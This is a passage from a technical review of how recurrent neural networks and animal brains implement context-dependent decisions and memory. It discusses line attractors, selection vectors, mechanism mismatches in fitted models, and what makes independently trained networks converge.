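The first term is the contribution of a change in the effective input, and the second is that of a change in the recurrent dynamics. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, by Pagan, Tang and colleagues, derives this equation and splits the input term in two. The part of Δi along the line attractor gives "direct input modulation", and the part perpendicular to it gives "indirect input modulation". The second term, Δs·ī, is "selection vector modulation".

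Three small networks illustrate these terms. Each has two units and a line attractor in the direction (1, 1), and displacements off the line halve at every step. When the stream is relevant, all three have s = (1, 0) and i = (1, 0), so a pulse has a lasting effect of 1. When it is irrelevant, each network reduces the effect to 0 in a different way. The last column gives the difference between contexts in the state's position along the line, measured as the average of the two units' activities.

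| Mechanism | s when irrelevant | i when irrelevant | s̄·Δi | Δs·ī | Difference after 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection vector modulation | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 |
| Indirect input modulation | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 |
| Direct input modulation | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

With direct input modulation, a pulse immediately moves the state farther along the line in one context than in the other. With either of the other mechanisms, the pulse initially moves the state equally far in both contexts, and a difference emerges only as the state relaxes. Measuring position along the line could therefore identify direct input modulation, but could not distinguish the other two mechanisms from each other.

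A larger response does not necessarily have a larger lasting effect. With the selection vector s = (1, 0), an input of (0, 3) moves the state three times as far as an input of (1, 0) but has no lasting effect. Pagan, Tang and colleagues point out that, because the effect on the choice also depends on the selection vector, a weaker neural response to a feature when it is irrelevant does not necessarily show that the brain blocks the feature early. Some researchers have argued that it does.

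### Rats that judge either the place or the pitch of a sound

Pagan, Tang and colleagues designed a version of the task in which they could measure the response to individual pulses. Rats heard a 1.3-second train of pulses, which were very short tones played at random times, about 40 per second. Each tone came from the left or the right and was either low (6.5 kHz) or high (14 kHz). In location trials, a rat had to turn towards the side that had played more tones. In frequency trials, it had to turn right if more of the tones were high and left if more were low. The same sounds could require opposite responses in the two contexts, which alternated in blocks.

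The study used 26 rats, most of which learned the task within two to five months. The researchers recorded 3,495 neurons from seven of them, five with electrodes in the frontal orienting fields and two in the medial prefrontal cortex. Temporarily silencing the frontal orienting fields in three other rats impaired performance, so the region contributes to the task.

During the sounds, choice-related activity moved along a nearly straight line, called the choice axis. The direction of this axis differed by an average of only 1.6 degrees between the two contexts. When the researchers plotted average activity as Mante and colleagues had, the rat trajectories resembled the monkey ones, including clear responses to the irrelevant feature. Judging by these plots alone, the animals appeared to share a mechanism.

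The researchers then estimated how each neuron responds to a single tone, using regression to separate the overlapping effects of successive tones. They projected these responses onto the choice axis and subtracted the irrelevant-context response from the relevant-context response. The result, which they call the differential pulse response, corresponds to the last column of the table. They summarized it by the slope of a fitted straight line. A slope of zero indicates direct input modulation, and a steep slope indicates one or both of the slower mechanisms.

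The slopes varied widely between rats and also within a rat, and a rat's slope for location did not appear to predict its slope for frequency. Noise might account for some of this variation, because the number of neurons recorded ranged from 54 in one rat to 2,047 in another. Comparing the slopes with behaviour is a useful way to check this.

Suppose a rat's choice depends on where its neural state lies along the choice axis when the sound ends. In the first two networks of the table, the effect of a pulse differs by 0.875 between contexts if it arrives three steps before the decision, but is the same in both if it arrives at the moment of decision. In the third network, the effect differs by 1 no matter when the pulse arrives. Rats with steep neural slopes should therefore be worse at ignoring irrelevant tones late in a trial than early on, relative to how much they use relevant tones, while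 rats with flat slopes should show no such pattern.

Pagan, Tang and colleagues tested this by estimating, from each rat's choices alone, how much weight it gave to tones at different times. They used tones from the first half of the sound for the neural slope and from the second half for the behavioural slope, so that the same tones could not produce a spurious match. The two slopes correlated at −0.73, in the predicted direction. This is good evidence that the neural differences are real, although it comes from only 14 points, two from each of seven rats.

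The measurement can't distinguish selection vector modulation from indirect input modulation, as the table shows. A very fast change in the recurrent dynamics could also look like a direct change in the input, if its effect is complete within the time resolution of the recording. The study therefore shows that the rats differ in how quickly context takes effect, but not where in the brain the change occurs.

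The monkey recordings also leave open which mechanism produced the activity. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues found two models that fit the recordings equally well. In one, the recurrent dynamics changed between contexts and the model relied on transient amplification of the inputs. The other needed only subtle changes in the inputs between contexts, which a visual inspection of the responses would probably miss.

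### One set of fixed points, three mechanisms

Researchers can calculate s and i exactly in an artificial network. Pagan, Tang and colleagues trained 1,000 RNNs on a version of the rats' task. Each network had 100 tanh units and its own random starting weights. Because the three terms add up to the total effect of context, the researchers could place each network in a triangle whose corners represent the three pure mechanisms. The trained networks clustered near the corner for selection vector modulation, so someone who examined only these networks might conclude that the task requires a change in the recurrent dynamics.

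The researchers then constructed networks at any chosen point in the triangle by keeping a trained network's recurrent weights and calculating new weights for the evidence inputs. For a network with pure direct input modulation, for example, the new input weights must make the other two terms zero, make s_I·i_I zero so that irrelevant pulses have no lasting effect, and keep the direct term positive. These are only a few linear conditions on 100 input weights, so many sets of weights can satisfy them.

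The constructed networks performed the task much as the rats did, and their averaged activity closely resembled the recordings wherever the networks lay in the triangle. The similarity is partly built in, because the procedure does not change the recurrent weights, the biases or the context cue, which determine the fixed points. A constructed network therefore has exactly the same fixed points as the trained network it came from, and the same Jacobian at each one. This strengthens the result as an argument about explanation, because two networks can share every fixed point, eigenvalue and recurrent weight and still ignore the irrelevant stream by different mechanisms.

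The trained networks also matched the animals poorly. Rats with flat slopes must rely largely on direct input modulation, which lies far from the corner where the trained networks clustered. All 1,000 networks were trained with the same procedure, so the clustering may reflect that procedure more than the task.

A position in the triangle is a fairly coarse description, because several different circuits can occupy the same point. The triangle also assumes that the line attractors of the two contexts are parallel. If they are not, a fourth term appears and the triangle becomes a tetrahedron. Position still constrains the circuit. A network whose recurrent weight matrix has rank 1, meaning that all its recurrent feedback goes through a single direction, can use only the two kinds of input modulation, because selection vector modulation requires a rank of at least 2.

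### One network, two descriptions

The distinction between changing the input and changing the recurrent dynamics depends on which variable we treat as the state. A unit's activation is its summed input before tanh, and its activity is the value after tanh. Pagan, Valente and colleagues (2023), in *Brief technical note on linearizing recurrent neural networks*, compare the linear approximations in these two variables. Let D be the diagonal matrix of the units' gains, which are the slopes of tanh at the fixed point. An external pulse u changes the activations by u and the activities by Du. The selection vectors for activations and activities, s_x and s_r, are related by s_x = D s_r, so

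s_x·u = s_r·(Du).

Describing a network by its activations or by its activities gives the same lasting effect, but the two descriptions can divide that effect differently between the input and the selection vector. In these networks, the context cue is a constant input that changes the gains. In the activation description, the input is always u, so only the selection vector can change with context, while in the activity description both the input Du and the selection vector s_r can change.

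In a two-unit example, all recurrent weights equal 2/3. The context cue halves the gain of the second unit when a stream is relevant and of the first unit when the stream is irrelevant. Each pulse is u = (4/3, −2/3).

| Variable | s, relevant | i, relevant | s, irrelevant | i, irrelevant | Products s·i | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities | (1, 1) | (4/3, −1/3) | (1, 1) | (2/3, −2/3) | 1 and 0 | only the input |
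| Activations | (1, 0.5) | (4/3, −2/3) | (0.5, 1) | (4/3, −2/3) | 1 and 0 | only the selection vector |

The two rows describe one network responding to the same pulses, but the effect of context is attributed entirely to the input in one row and entirely to the recurrent dynamics in the other. Mante and colleagues used activations, so they could not have detected input modulation even if their network relied on it. The 2013 conclusion about trained networks still held when Pagan, Tang and colleagues analysed the 1,000 networks by their activities, because the networks clustered near selection vector modulation.

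Most changes of coordinates have less effect. If we apply the same invertible linear map in both contexts, s̄·Δi and Δs·ī keep their values. Converting activations to activities changes them because D differs between contexts. The division of the input term into direct and indirect parts is more sensitive to the choice of coordinates, since even a shear that is the same in both contexts can make perpendicular directions oblique.

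A practical reason to prefer activities is that they correspond roughly to the firing rates that electrodes record. But the example shows that "input modulation" can happen inside the recurrent circuit. The external pulse never changes, and the effective input differs only because the receiving units have different gains. Showing that the change occurs in a sensory area would require recording there.

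### A memory held in place and a memory passed along

The networks considered so far all have line attractors. In delayed recall, a network must reproduce a pulse after a delay, which it can do with or without a line attractor. Qian and Pehlevan show why a network's activity may not reveal that it lacks one.

Suppose a network has to output 1 two steps after a pulse. It can use one unit that excites itself with weight 1, so its activity stays at 1. It can also use a chain in which unit C drives unit B and unit B drives unit A, with each connection multiplying the activity by 10. The pulse enters C at 0.01, becomes 0.1 in B and reaches 1 in A, which provides the output.

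Unit A accounts for 99 per cent of the squared activity in the chain, so a plot of the direction with the greatest variance would show almost only A. But adding 0.01 to A when the pulse arrives does not change the later output, because A has no connection to itself or to the other units. Unit C has the least activity but matters most for the memory during the delay, and adding 0.01 to it doubles the output.

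Qian and Pehlevan looked for the best linear networks under two penalties, one on total squared activity and one on total squared weights. When weights are heavily penalized, the best network has a single persistent direction and a recurrent matrix of rank 1. Gradient descent from small starting weights finds a solution of this kind. When activity is heavily penalized, the best networks resemble amplifying chains, though with some feedback.

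For a delay τ, a single persistent direction aligned with the readout has an activity penalty of at least about 2.7τ, while a long chain of N units with strong amplification can reduce it to about πτ/N. With 100 units, that is less than an eightieth of the single direction's penalty. Longer chains need larger weights, so the best length depends on λ, the strength of the penalty on weights relative to the penalty on activity. In a simplified calculation, the best length scales as λ^(−1/4), so λ must fall by a factor of 16 for the length to double.

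As the penalty on weights decreased, the effective rank of the recurrent matrix rose steadily in the optimised networks, but the effective dimension of the activity, a measure of how many directions share the variance, stayed small. Someone recording these networks would see low-dimensional activity in all of them and might infer that a few recurrent directions produce it, which would be true only of the low-rank networks.

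Noise makes the hidden directions harder to hide. Let x(t) be the network's response to a pulse of size 1, and let q(t) measure how strongly a small push at time t affects the final output. If we add a second copy of x(t) to the state, the final output goes from 1 to 2. Therefore

x(t)·q(t) = 1

throughout the delay. In the three-unit chain, the products are 0.01 × 100, then 0.1 × 10, then 1 × 1. A network can keep its activity low only by making the output very sensitive to small disturbances, including noise. If every unit receives independent noise of variance v at each step, the output noise has variance 3v in the self-exciting unit and 10,101v in the chain.

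In general, E_x·E_q is at least τ², where E_x is the total squared activity and E_q is the output variance caused by noise of unit strength. When Qian and Pehlevan added a penalty on noise sensitivity, activity in the best networks could no longer shrink almost to nothing during the delay, and activity in directions other than the readout became visible. The dimension of the activity then grew with the rank of the weights. Activity plots should therefore be a better guide to recurrent structure in circuits that have to withstand noise.

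The same trade-off appeared in tanh networks that had to remember one of two stimuli. When large weights were heavily penalised, the networks stored the stimuli at two stable fixed points. When the penalty was weak enough, these fixed points disappeared and the networks used precisely timed transients instead. Earlier studies may therefore have found stable fixed points across networks trained on memory tasks partly because their training methods favoured small weights. Qian and Pehlevan studied only tasks with a single item to remember, and the trade-off could be different when several memories interfere.

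### Attractors that only the fitted model has

Neuroscientists also fit RNNs directly to recorded activity, usually from a small fraction of the circuit, and then look for attractors in the fitted model. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this procedure recovers the right mechanism by applying it to simulated circuits with known mechanisms.

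Two circuits integrated their input, one with a line attractor and the other with a feedforward chain. The researchers fitted a linear model with five hidden dimensions to the activity of 5 per cent of the neurons in each circuit. Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both appeared to contain a line attractor, even though the feedforward chain had no slow direction. Earlier work had taken a ratio above 2 between a model's two slowest time constants as evidence of an approximate line attractor. The ratio exceeded 64 in both models.

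A simpler case shows how the error arises. Suppose we record only neurons 1 to 25 of a long chain driven by noise, in which neuron 2 drives neuron 1, neuron 3 drives neuron 2 and so on. As the chain gets longer, the fitted model recovers all the connections among the recorded neurons. But neuron 25 receives its input from neuron 26, which is unrecorded. In place of that input, the model has a self-connection close to 1 on neuron 25, which produces an eigenvalue near 1 that looks like a line attractor.

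The fitted models mostly err by adding attractors that the circuit lacks. When the true circuit had symmetric connections and a line attractor, the fitted model recovered it even when fitted to only 5 per cent of the neurons. False attractors came from fitting circuits with non-normal connectivity, which can amplify activity temporarily as the chain does. Models fitted to some circuits with a rank-2 recurrent matrix had a false line attractor, and models fitted to some with rank 3 had a false plane attractor. With tanh units, the fitted models also contained false fixed points and limit cycles. Qian and colleagues found mismatches with four different fitting methods, and adding hidden units to stand in for the missing neurons did not remove them. Finding a line attractor in a model fitted to partial recordings is therefore weak evidence that the circuit has one.

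Standard ways of choosing a model make this problem worse, because researchers often pick the smallest number of hidden dimensions that explains most of the variance. That number would be at most two for either integrator. A model that small cannot contain a long chain, so it can produce a long memory only with a large eigenvalue. Delay embedding, the first step of DSA, did not appear to distinguish the two integrators either.

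*Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) examines models trained on the current and voltage of a simulated nerve cell that follows the Hodgkin–Huxley equations. Giving the models additional current branches made their solutions more alike, but agreement among fitted models is not enough to establish that they have recovered the cell's dynamics.

Knowing the wiring may help more. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) fitted models to a simulated zebrafish circuit. An unconstrained model largely missed the connections from one population to another and relied on false recurrent dynamics within the second population. A model given information about which of these connections existed, but not how strong they were, recovered their signs and the pattern of their strengths. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* similarly found that recordings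 from a few neurons were enough to predict the activity of unrecorded ones well above chance when the model had a complete map of the connections, but not without the map.

### What the coarser description still explains

These results are consistent with the shared description where the networks do have line attractors. Every network in the triangle accumulates evidence along a line of stable states, which explains why it retains the total during a silent gap between pulses. This explanation works equally well whether context acts on the input or on the selection vector, and it is easier to test than a detailed account of one network's weights.

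The rat study supports this reply, because a coarse description of the dynamics made it possible to understand how individual rats differed. Pagan, Tang and colleagues assumed that all their rats use a line attractor and that behaviour depends on the position along it. From these assumptions they predicted how differences in neural activity should correspond to differences in behaviour, without knowing each rat's exact mechanism, and the data matched this prediction.

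However, we cannot tell from the line attractor how the network distinguishes the contexts. We need to know this to predict what will happen if an experimenter alters the sensory input in one context but leaves the recurrent circuit unchanged.

Some shared descriptions are false for some of the networks. A chain that recalls a pulse has no line attractor, so describing it as a line attractor is a mistake rather than a simplification. The chain and a line-attractor network both carry information about the pulse across the delay, but any network that solves the task must do that. A useful shared description has to be true of all the networks and include something the task does not already require.

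### Perturbations that would decide

The equation for Δ(s·i) suggests a direct test of whether context changes the input or the selection vector. Ordinary pulses provide two of the relevant products, s_R·i_R and s_I·i_I. The experimenter can obtain the other two by exchanging the inputs: in the relevant context, displace the state by the vector that a pulse normally produces in the irrelevant context, and vice versa. These tests give s_R·i_I and s_I·i_R. The contribution of the input is then

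s̄·Δi = ½(s_R·i_R − s_R·i_I + s_I·i_R − s_I·i_I).

In the table of three mechanisms, the four products in this order are 1, 1, 0 and 0 for the first network and 1, 0, 1 and 0 for the second. The input contributes nothing in the first network and everything in the second. The differential pulse response could not distinguish these networks, but two artificial displacements can.

The test is simple in an artificial network, where we can set the hidden state directly. In an animal, the experimenter would have to produce the same pattern of firing rates across a population in both contexts. Injecting the same current would not guarantee this, because the gains that convert current into firing rates may depend on context. In the two-unit example with changing gains, a fixed current would have different lasting effects in the two contexts even though the selection vector for activities stays the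 same. The experimenter therefore needs to measure the immediate change in firing rates as well as the lasting effect.

We can distinguish a line attractor from a chain by perturbing the network's state during the delay. A perturbation along a line attractor should persist, and one off it should leave only the component that the selection vector picks out. In a chain, a perturbation to the final stage soon vanishes, while a small one to an early stage grows on its way to the output. Testing only the directions of greatest variance is therefore a poor choice, because it could miss the early stages.

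Qian and Pehlevan ran such a test on networks trained to reproduce a choice signal from mouse motor cortex. During the delay, they pushed the networks' activity either along the axis that encodes the choice or along directions with little variance, and counted how often the output switched between left and right. The stronger the pressure to keep activity low, the more often pushes along the low-variance directions flipped the choice. Networks trained with noise and moderate pressure best matched the results reported in mice. The networks with the smallest weights, which are closest to what standard training produces, matched less well.

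A strong push also revealed differences between the zebrafish models. The unconstrained model oscillated and relaxed at the wrong rate, while the model with information about the wiring closely followed the true circuit. Qian and colleagues also cite an experiment in monkeys by O'Shea, Duncker and others that used light to stimulate neurons in motor cortex. Models with unrestricted weights did not readily predict the responses, but models restricted to low-rank weights captured how quickly the activity returned to its usual low-dimensional space. It is still unclear how precisely a stimulus must target particular neurons to distinguish a line attractor from a chain.

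Stimulation data also require suitable models. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) gives conditions for "affine identifiability", meaning that a model can recover hidden states up to a linear map and a shift. If the same map and shift apply in both contexts, they leave s̄·Δi and Δs·ī unchanged, so this ambiguity would not prevent a researcher from separating changes in the input from changes in the recurrent dynamics. It could still make direct and indirect input modulation harder to distinguish. Stimulation can also swamp the recording at the stimulated site. The researchers had to exclude those channels from their analysis of human recordings, losing data from the site where the perturbation enters the circuit.

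## What makes independently trained networks agree more or less

Qian and Pehlevan switched their networks from a persistent memory to an amplifying chain by changing how heavily they penalised large weights. Degeneracy, the extent to which trained networks differ from one another, may likewise depend on the researcher's choices of task, network and training, with some choices reducing it and others increasing it. Huang and colleagues tested this idea on 3,400 RNNs in a study presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

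### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed the contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions to a hard task are more likely to resemble each other. They count task A as harder than task B if every system that solves A can also solve B, which makes the solutions to A a subset of the solutions to B. If simple tasks have many different solutions, we may learn little about the brain from a network trained on a simplified laboratory task, and neuroscientists should prefer demanding, natural tasks.

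The subset argument limits the number of solutions but does not guarantee that they are similar. Suppose ten solutions lie along a line, with one at 0, eight at 0.5 and one at 1. Their mean pairwise distance is 0.2. If a harder task rules out the eight in the middle, the remaining two are 1 apart.

An opposing intuition is that complex tasks can be solved in more ways. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), a paper on motor control, describes one version, in which a demanding task engages the whole circuit, so its degeneracy should be high. The paper adds that a few very different solutions are more degenerate than many nearly identical ones, and concludes that only measurement can settle the question. Another version applies directly to RNNs. If a network can hold one pulse height either at slow points or on a limit cycle, a network that makes three such comparisons at once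 could use limit cycles for none, one, two or all three.

Much depends on what makes the task harder. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) points out that a boulder makes a maze more complex but can make the task simpler by blocking wrong paths. A network with one linear unit shows a similar ambiguity. If the rule is hₜ = w·hₜ₋₁ and the unit must hold its starting value after ten steps, then w¹⁰ = 1, so w can be 1 or −1. With w = −1 the activity changes sign at every step and returns to its starting value at every even one. (*A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) notes a sign-flipping solution of this kind in linear RNNs trained only on their final output, and excludes it through the way training starts.)

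Making the task harder leaves fewer solutions, but it does not always leave fewer kinds of solution. If the unit must hold the value after both ten and eleven steps, only w = 1 works, so one of the two kinds disappears. If the delay instead grows from ten steps to twenty, both kinds survive, but each allows a narrower range of w. Keeping the value within 5 per cent requires the magnitude of w to lie between 0.995 and 1.005 for ten steps, and between 0.997 and 1.002 for twenty.

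### Three scores for disagreement

Huang and colleagues trained vanilla tanh networks, usually with 128 units, on the flip-flop task, sine-wave generation, delayed discrimination and path integration, in which the network receives a speed and a direction at each step and must output its current position. They ran 68 conditions with 50 random seeds each, and stopped training soon after the error fell below a threshold so that the networks had similar training errors.

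Their behavioural score comes from an off-distribution test. They doubled the delay in delayed discrimination and the length of the trial in the other tasks, measured each network's mean squared error, and took the standard deviation of the 50 errors. The dynamical score is the mean DSA distance over all 1,225 pairs of networks, calculated from activity on the training trials. For the weights, they used

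d(W₁, W₂) = min over P of ‖W₁ − PᵀW₂P‖_F,

where W₁ and W₂ are two recurrent weight matrices and P is a permutation, which renumbers the units.

Comparing two halves of a single network's recorded activity showed how large a DSA distance arises from sampling alone. Networks that differed only in their random seeds were on average about ten times as far apart as the two halves, so their dynamics were measurably different.

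They varied four factors and reported the direction of each effect:

| As this factor increases | Distance between dynamics | Distance between weights | Spread of off-distribution error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | falls | rises | falls |
| Strength of feature learning | falls | rises | rises |
| Number of units | falls | falls | falls |
| Low-rank or sparse regularisation | falls | falls | falls |

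### More channels, longer delays and extra outputs

Huang and colleagues made tasks more complex in three ways. They added independent input and output channels, increasing the number from 3 to 32 in the flip-flop task. In delayed discrimination, they also lengthened the delay and, in a separate experiment, required the network to report how much the two pulses differed as well as which was higher. Each change made the dynamics more similar across networks and the weights less similar. The extra output in delayed discrimination also gave the networks additional line attractors. Adding channels had the same effects on dynamics and weights in GRUs trained to generate sine waves, as did adding variables in vanilla networks trained to predict a chaotic system.

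The flip-flop task shows why a hard task might force networks to agree. With 32 channels, a network must remember any of 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations of signs. Training under the published settings covered at most 983 million time steps, so no network could have seen every combination. To handle the combinations it hasn't seen, a network must treat the channels more or less separately, for instance with one switch per channel. With three channels there are only eight combinations, and a network could learn each one individually.

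Some of the fall in DSA distance on harder tasks may come from the measure itself, because the noise floor also fell as tasks became harder. For the flip-flop networks, the floor's 95 per cent interval went from 0.011–0.013 at the easiest level to 0.006–0.009 at the hardest. Across the four tasks, the midpoint of the interval fell by between a quarter and a half. The floor compares each network with itself, so greater agreement between networks cannot explain its decline. Dividing each mean distance by the floor for the same condition would give a fairer comparison.

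The other problem is that DSA does not separate the effect of the inputs from that of the recurrent connections. In the flip-flop task, each channel switches with probability 0.3 per step. If that means each channel receives a pulse on 30 per cent of steps, about 34 per cent of steps have no pulses with three channels, 6 per cent with eight and 0.3 per cent with 16. In the most complex versions, the networks therefore almost never run without input, and similar pulses could make their activity look alike. This objection does not apply to the longer delay, which gives the network more time without input and still reduced the DSA distance.

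When Huang and colleagues used SVCCA to compare the networks' representational geometry instead of their dynamics, the four factors did not produce the same consistent pattern. A researcher who matches networks to recordings by geometry therefore cannot assume that a harder task will make the networks more alike.

### Lazy and rich learning

In lazy learning, a network's weights change only slightly, and it solves the task by recombining the features that its random starting weights provide. In rich learning, also called feature learning, training reshapes the network's hidden activity to suit the task.

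Dividing a network's output by a larger number forces training to change the network more, as a model with two weights, u and v, shows. Its output is uv/γ, and both weights start at 1. To raise the output by 1, training must raise the product uv by γ. If γ = 0.1, the product goes from 1 to 1.1 and each weight grows by about 5 per cent. If γ = 10, it goes from 1 to 11 and each weight more than triples.

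Huang and colleagues measured feature learning in two ways. One was the distance between the recurrent weights before and after training. The other, kernel alignment, uses the neural tangent kernel, a table that gives, for each pair of inputs, how far a small training step on one would change the output for the other. If K₀ and K_T are the kernels before and after training, the alignment is

Tr(K_T K₀) / (‖K_T‖_F ‖K₀‖_F).

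An alignment of 1 means the kernel has kept its shape, and lower values indicate stronger feature learning. Training on harder tasks moved the weights further and lowered the alignment, presumably because random features were no longer good enough to solve them.

This suggested that feature learning might cause some of the effects of task complexity. To test this, they kept the task fixed and raised γ. The dynamics became more similar and the weights more different, as they had with harder tasks. Networks with low γ depended more on their starting features, which differ from seed to seed, so their dynamics remained less similar even though their weights had changed less.

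### Why weights can scatter while dynamics converge

Part of the scatter arises because weights that move further during training end up further apart, unless they move in similar directions. Two random 128-unit matrices drawn from the study's starting range are about 9.2 apart before any renumbering. If training moves each by 5 in unrelated directions, the distance grows to 11.6, and if it moves each by 10, the distance grows to 16.9. Huang and colleagues give this as one explanation. They also suggest that solutions to a harder task occupy thinner slices of weight space and lie further from one another.

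The dynamics can still converge because many weight matrices produce the same dynamics. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) cites the result as support for its formal version of the principle, and attributes the scatter in the weights to permutations, rescalings, and redundant or unused units. Permutations cannot explain the scatter here because the weight score already removes them. Rescaling is not an exact symmetry of tanh units, because doubling the input to tanh doesn't double its output. Redundant and unused units remain a plausible explanation.

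Tanh networks have another exact symmetry that the score doesn't account for. Reversing the sign of a unit's activity, along with its bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. If two units excite each other with weight 1, reversing one of them makes them inhibit each other with weight −1. The weight matrices before and after the reversal are 2.83 apart, twice the norm of either, and renumbering the units doesn't bring them closer. The DSA distance between the two networks is zero, because reversing a sign is a reflection. Some of the reported scatter may therefore be between networks that differ only in signs. Larger learned weights would increase this false distance, so it would be useful to check the results for hard tasks with a matching procedure that allows sign reversals.

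### Similar dynamics with different behaviour on longer trials

Stronger feature learning (higher γ) made the networks' dynamics more similar but their off-distribution errors more varied. In delayed discrimination, sine-wave generation and path integration, networks with higher γ also had larger average errors on the longer trials. Huang and colleagues suggest that the networks overfit the training trials.

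The two scores also describe different parts of a network's activity. DSA covers the training trials, while the behavioural score depends on what happens when the network keeps running after those trials end. Suppose two networks each store a position along a direction, one with an eigenvalue of 0.999 and the other with 1.001. After 100 steps, they hold 90 and 111 per cent of the original value. After 200, they hold 82 and 122 per cent, and the squared errors have roughly quadrupled. The eigenvalues differ by only 0.002, which is below the noise floor for DSA in all four tasks. Two networks can therefore have almost identical dynamics according to DSA but hold increasingly different values on a longer trial.

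This explains the gap between the scores, but not why the gap grows with γ, which is what overfitting would have to explain. A simpler possibility is that the spread grows because the errors do. If every network's error tripled, the standard deviation would triple too, but the errors would vary no more relative to their average. The standard deviation also misses some disagreement, since two networks that make opposite mistakes of the same size have equal errors. Comparing their outputs directly would reveal the difference.

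### Wider networks and penalties on the weights

The effect of width is hard to isolate because, under the usual scaling, changing a network's width also tends to change how much feature learning it does. A wider network can learn the task with a smaller change in each weight, so it tends to learn more lazily.

To separate the effect of width from that of feature learning, Huang and colleagues used the maximal update parametrisation (μP), which rescales the initial weights, the output and the learning rate as the network grows, to keep activities, gradients and weight updates the same size. The output is the readout divided by γN, where N is the number of units, so that γ sets the strength of feature learning at every width. In most tasks, mean kernel alignment changed by less than 0.1 between the widths they compared (64, 128 and 256 units). In delayed discrimination, wider networks still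 learned slightly more lazily, which on its own should have made their dynamics less similar, but their dynamics became more similar.

Without μP, the result reversed in one case, the three-channel flip-flop task. The widest networks learned much more lazily, and their dynamics differed more from one another than those of narrower networks did. Adding units therefore makes dynamics more similar only if it doesn't weaken feature learning too much.

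The fall in weight distance with width is less informative, because wider networks would appear more alike on this measure even if training had no effect on their agreement. To compare networks of different sizes, the researchers divided each distance by N², the number of entries in the matrix, but the distance between random matrices grows more slowly than N². For two unrelated matrices with μP starting weights, this normalized distance halves between 64 and 256 units. It falls by a factor of eight if the matrices include the 1/N scaling that μP applies inside the update rule.

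Regularisation adds a penalty to the training error. The low-rank penalty is on the sum of the recurrent matrix's singular values, which concentrates the connections in a few directions. The sparsity penalty is on the sum of the absolute weights, which drives many of them to zero. Both penalties lowered all three scores. Huang and colleagues reason that the penalties remove features the task does not need, and that much of the variation between seeds lies in those features. Here too, the weight score should fall somewhat automatically, because halving both matrices halves the distance between them.

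Huang and colleagues recommend harder tasks, larger networks or regularisation for finding shared mechanisms, and smaller or lazier networks for modelling differences between individuals. However, a regularisation penalty can favour one mechanism over another, as Qian and Pehlevan's weight and activity penalties did. It need not single out one mechanism, though, since Qian and Pehlevan also constructed a feedforward chain and an oscillating network that both come within a constant factor of the lowest possible activity penalty.

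### A falling average does not count kinds of solution

Suppose that 50 networks fall into two tight groups of 25, with negligible distances within each group and a distance d between the groups. Of the 1,225 pairs, 625 cross from one group to the other, so the mean distance is 625d/1,225, or 0.51d. A single diffuse group in which every pair is 0.51d apart has the same mean. Other populations make the mean still harder to interpret:

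| Population of 50 networks | Kinds of solution | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|
| Two tight groups of 25, d apart | 2 | 0.51d |
| One diffuse group, every pair 0.51d apart | 1 | 0.51d |
| Tight groups of 45 and 5, d apart | 2 | 0.18d |
| Five tight groups of 10, every two groups 0.5d apart | 5 | 0.41d |

The mean distance between networks falls by almost two thirds when the split between two kinds of solution changes from 25 and 25 networks to 45 and 5, even though both kinds are still present. It also falls if we replace two very different kinds with five that are closer together. The mean is a sensible measure of how far apart two randomly chosen networks are likely to be, but we can't use it to determine whether the networks share one mechanism.

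The full list of distances would be more informative than the mean, because two tight groups produce many distances near zero and many near d, with none in between, while the diffuse group produces a single peak. Huang and colleagues do show two-dimensional maps in which the flip-flop networks move closer together as the number of channels rises. These maps are better evidence than the mean alone, but the 2019 survey by Maheswaranathan and colleagues had already found a largely shared topology in flip-flop networks, among others.

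Turner and colleagues found many types of solution to delayed discrimination, including slow points and limit cycles, whereas Huang and colleagues describe their networks as holding the first pulse at fixed points. Huang and colleagues leave tasks with several qualitatively different solutions to future work, and suggest testing whether particular factors make some of those solutions more common. Their own delayed discrimination networks may already allow such a test. A longer delay reduced the mean distance, perhaps because each type of solution became more uniform, as in the example with one linear unit, or because one type became rare. The second explanation is plausible because longer delays left only limit cycles at some learning rates in the experiments of Kurtkaya and colleagues. Sorting the networks by type at each delay would distinguish the two explanations.

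The study also varies only the random seed within each condition, so it compares GRUs only with other GRUs. It does not measure whether a GRU and a vanilla network become more alike as a task gets harder, and therefore does not test universality across architectures, the subject of the 2019 survey.

### A theorem for feedforward networks

Yamins and Nayebi try to formalize the contravariance principle, which requires a definition of hardness. They call a unit "used" if its nonlinearity affects the next layer during the task. For a rectified linear unit, this means that its input crosses zero on some task inputs and at least one of its outgoing weights is nonzero. For a given network design, layer and level of error, the hardness of a task is the smallest number m of used units with which the network can solve it.

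One of their theorems concerns two networks whose activity matches in two adjacent layers, up to a linear map and a shift. If the earlier layer has d units and the task needs at least m of them to be used, at least a fraction m/d of the units must have individual counterparts in the other network. For example, if a task needs 60 used units in a layer of 100, at least 60 per cent of the units must match. This is because each used unit bends the activity where its input crosses zero, and a linear map cannot remove or move that bend. Another theorem covers minimal networks, which have no redundant units. If two of them match at the final layer, they also match at the earlier layers, except for a set of weights with zero probability under a uniform distribution.

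These proofs cover feedforward networks with rectified linear units or a smooth version of them, and parts of transformers. Yamins and Nayebi expect the ideas to extend to RNNs. They acknowledge that trained networks may not be minimal, and that training might favour the exceptional weights, though they see no reason to think it does. Minimality is a strong assumption for a 128-unit RNN that only has to compare two pulses.

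The theorem does not explain the effect of width either. Adding units while keeping the task fixed raises d but not m, so the guaranteed share of matching units, m/d, shrinks. Yet the wider RNNs had more similar dynamics. The two results are compatible because m/d is only a minimum, but something besides the hardness of the task must make wide networks agree.

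## Whether agreement comes from the task or from the training method

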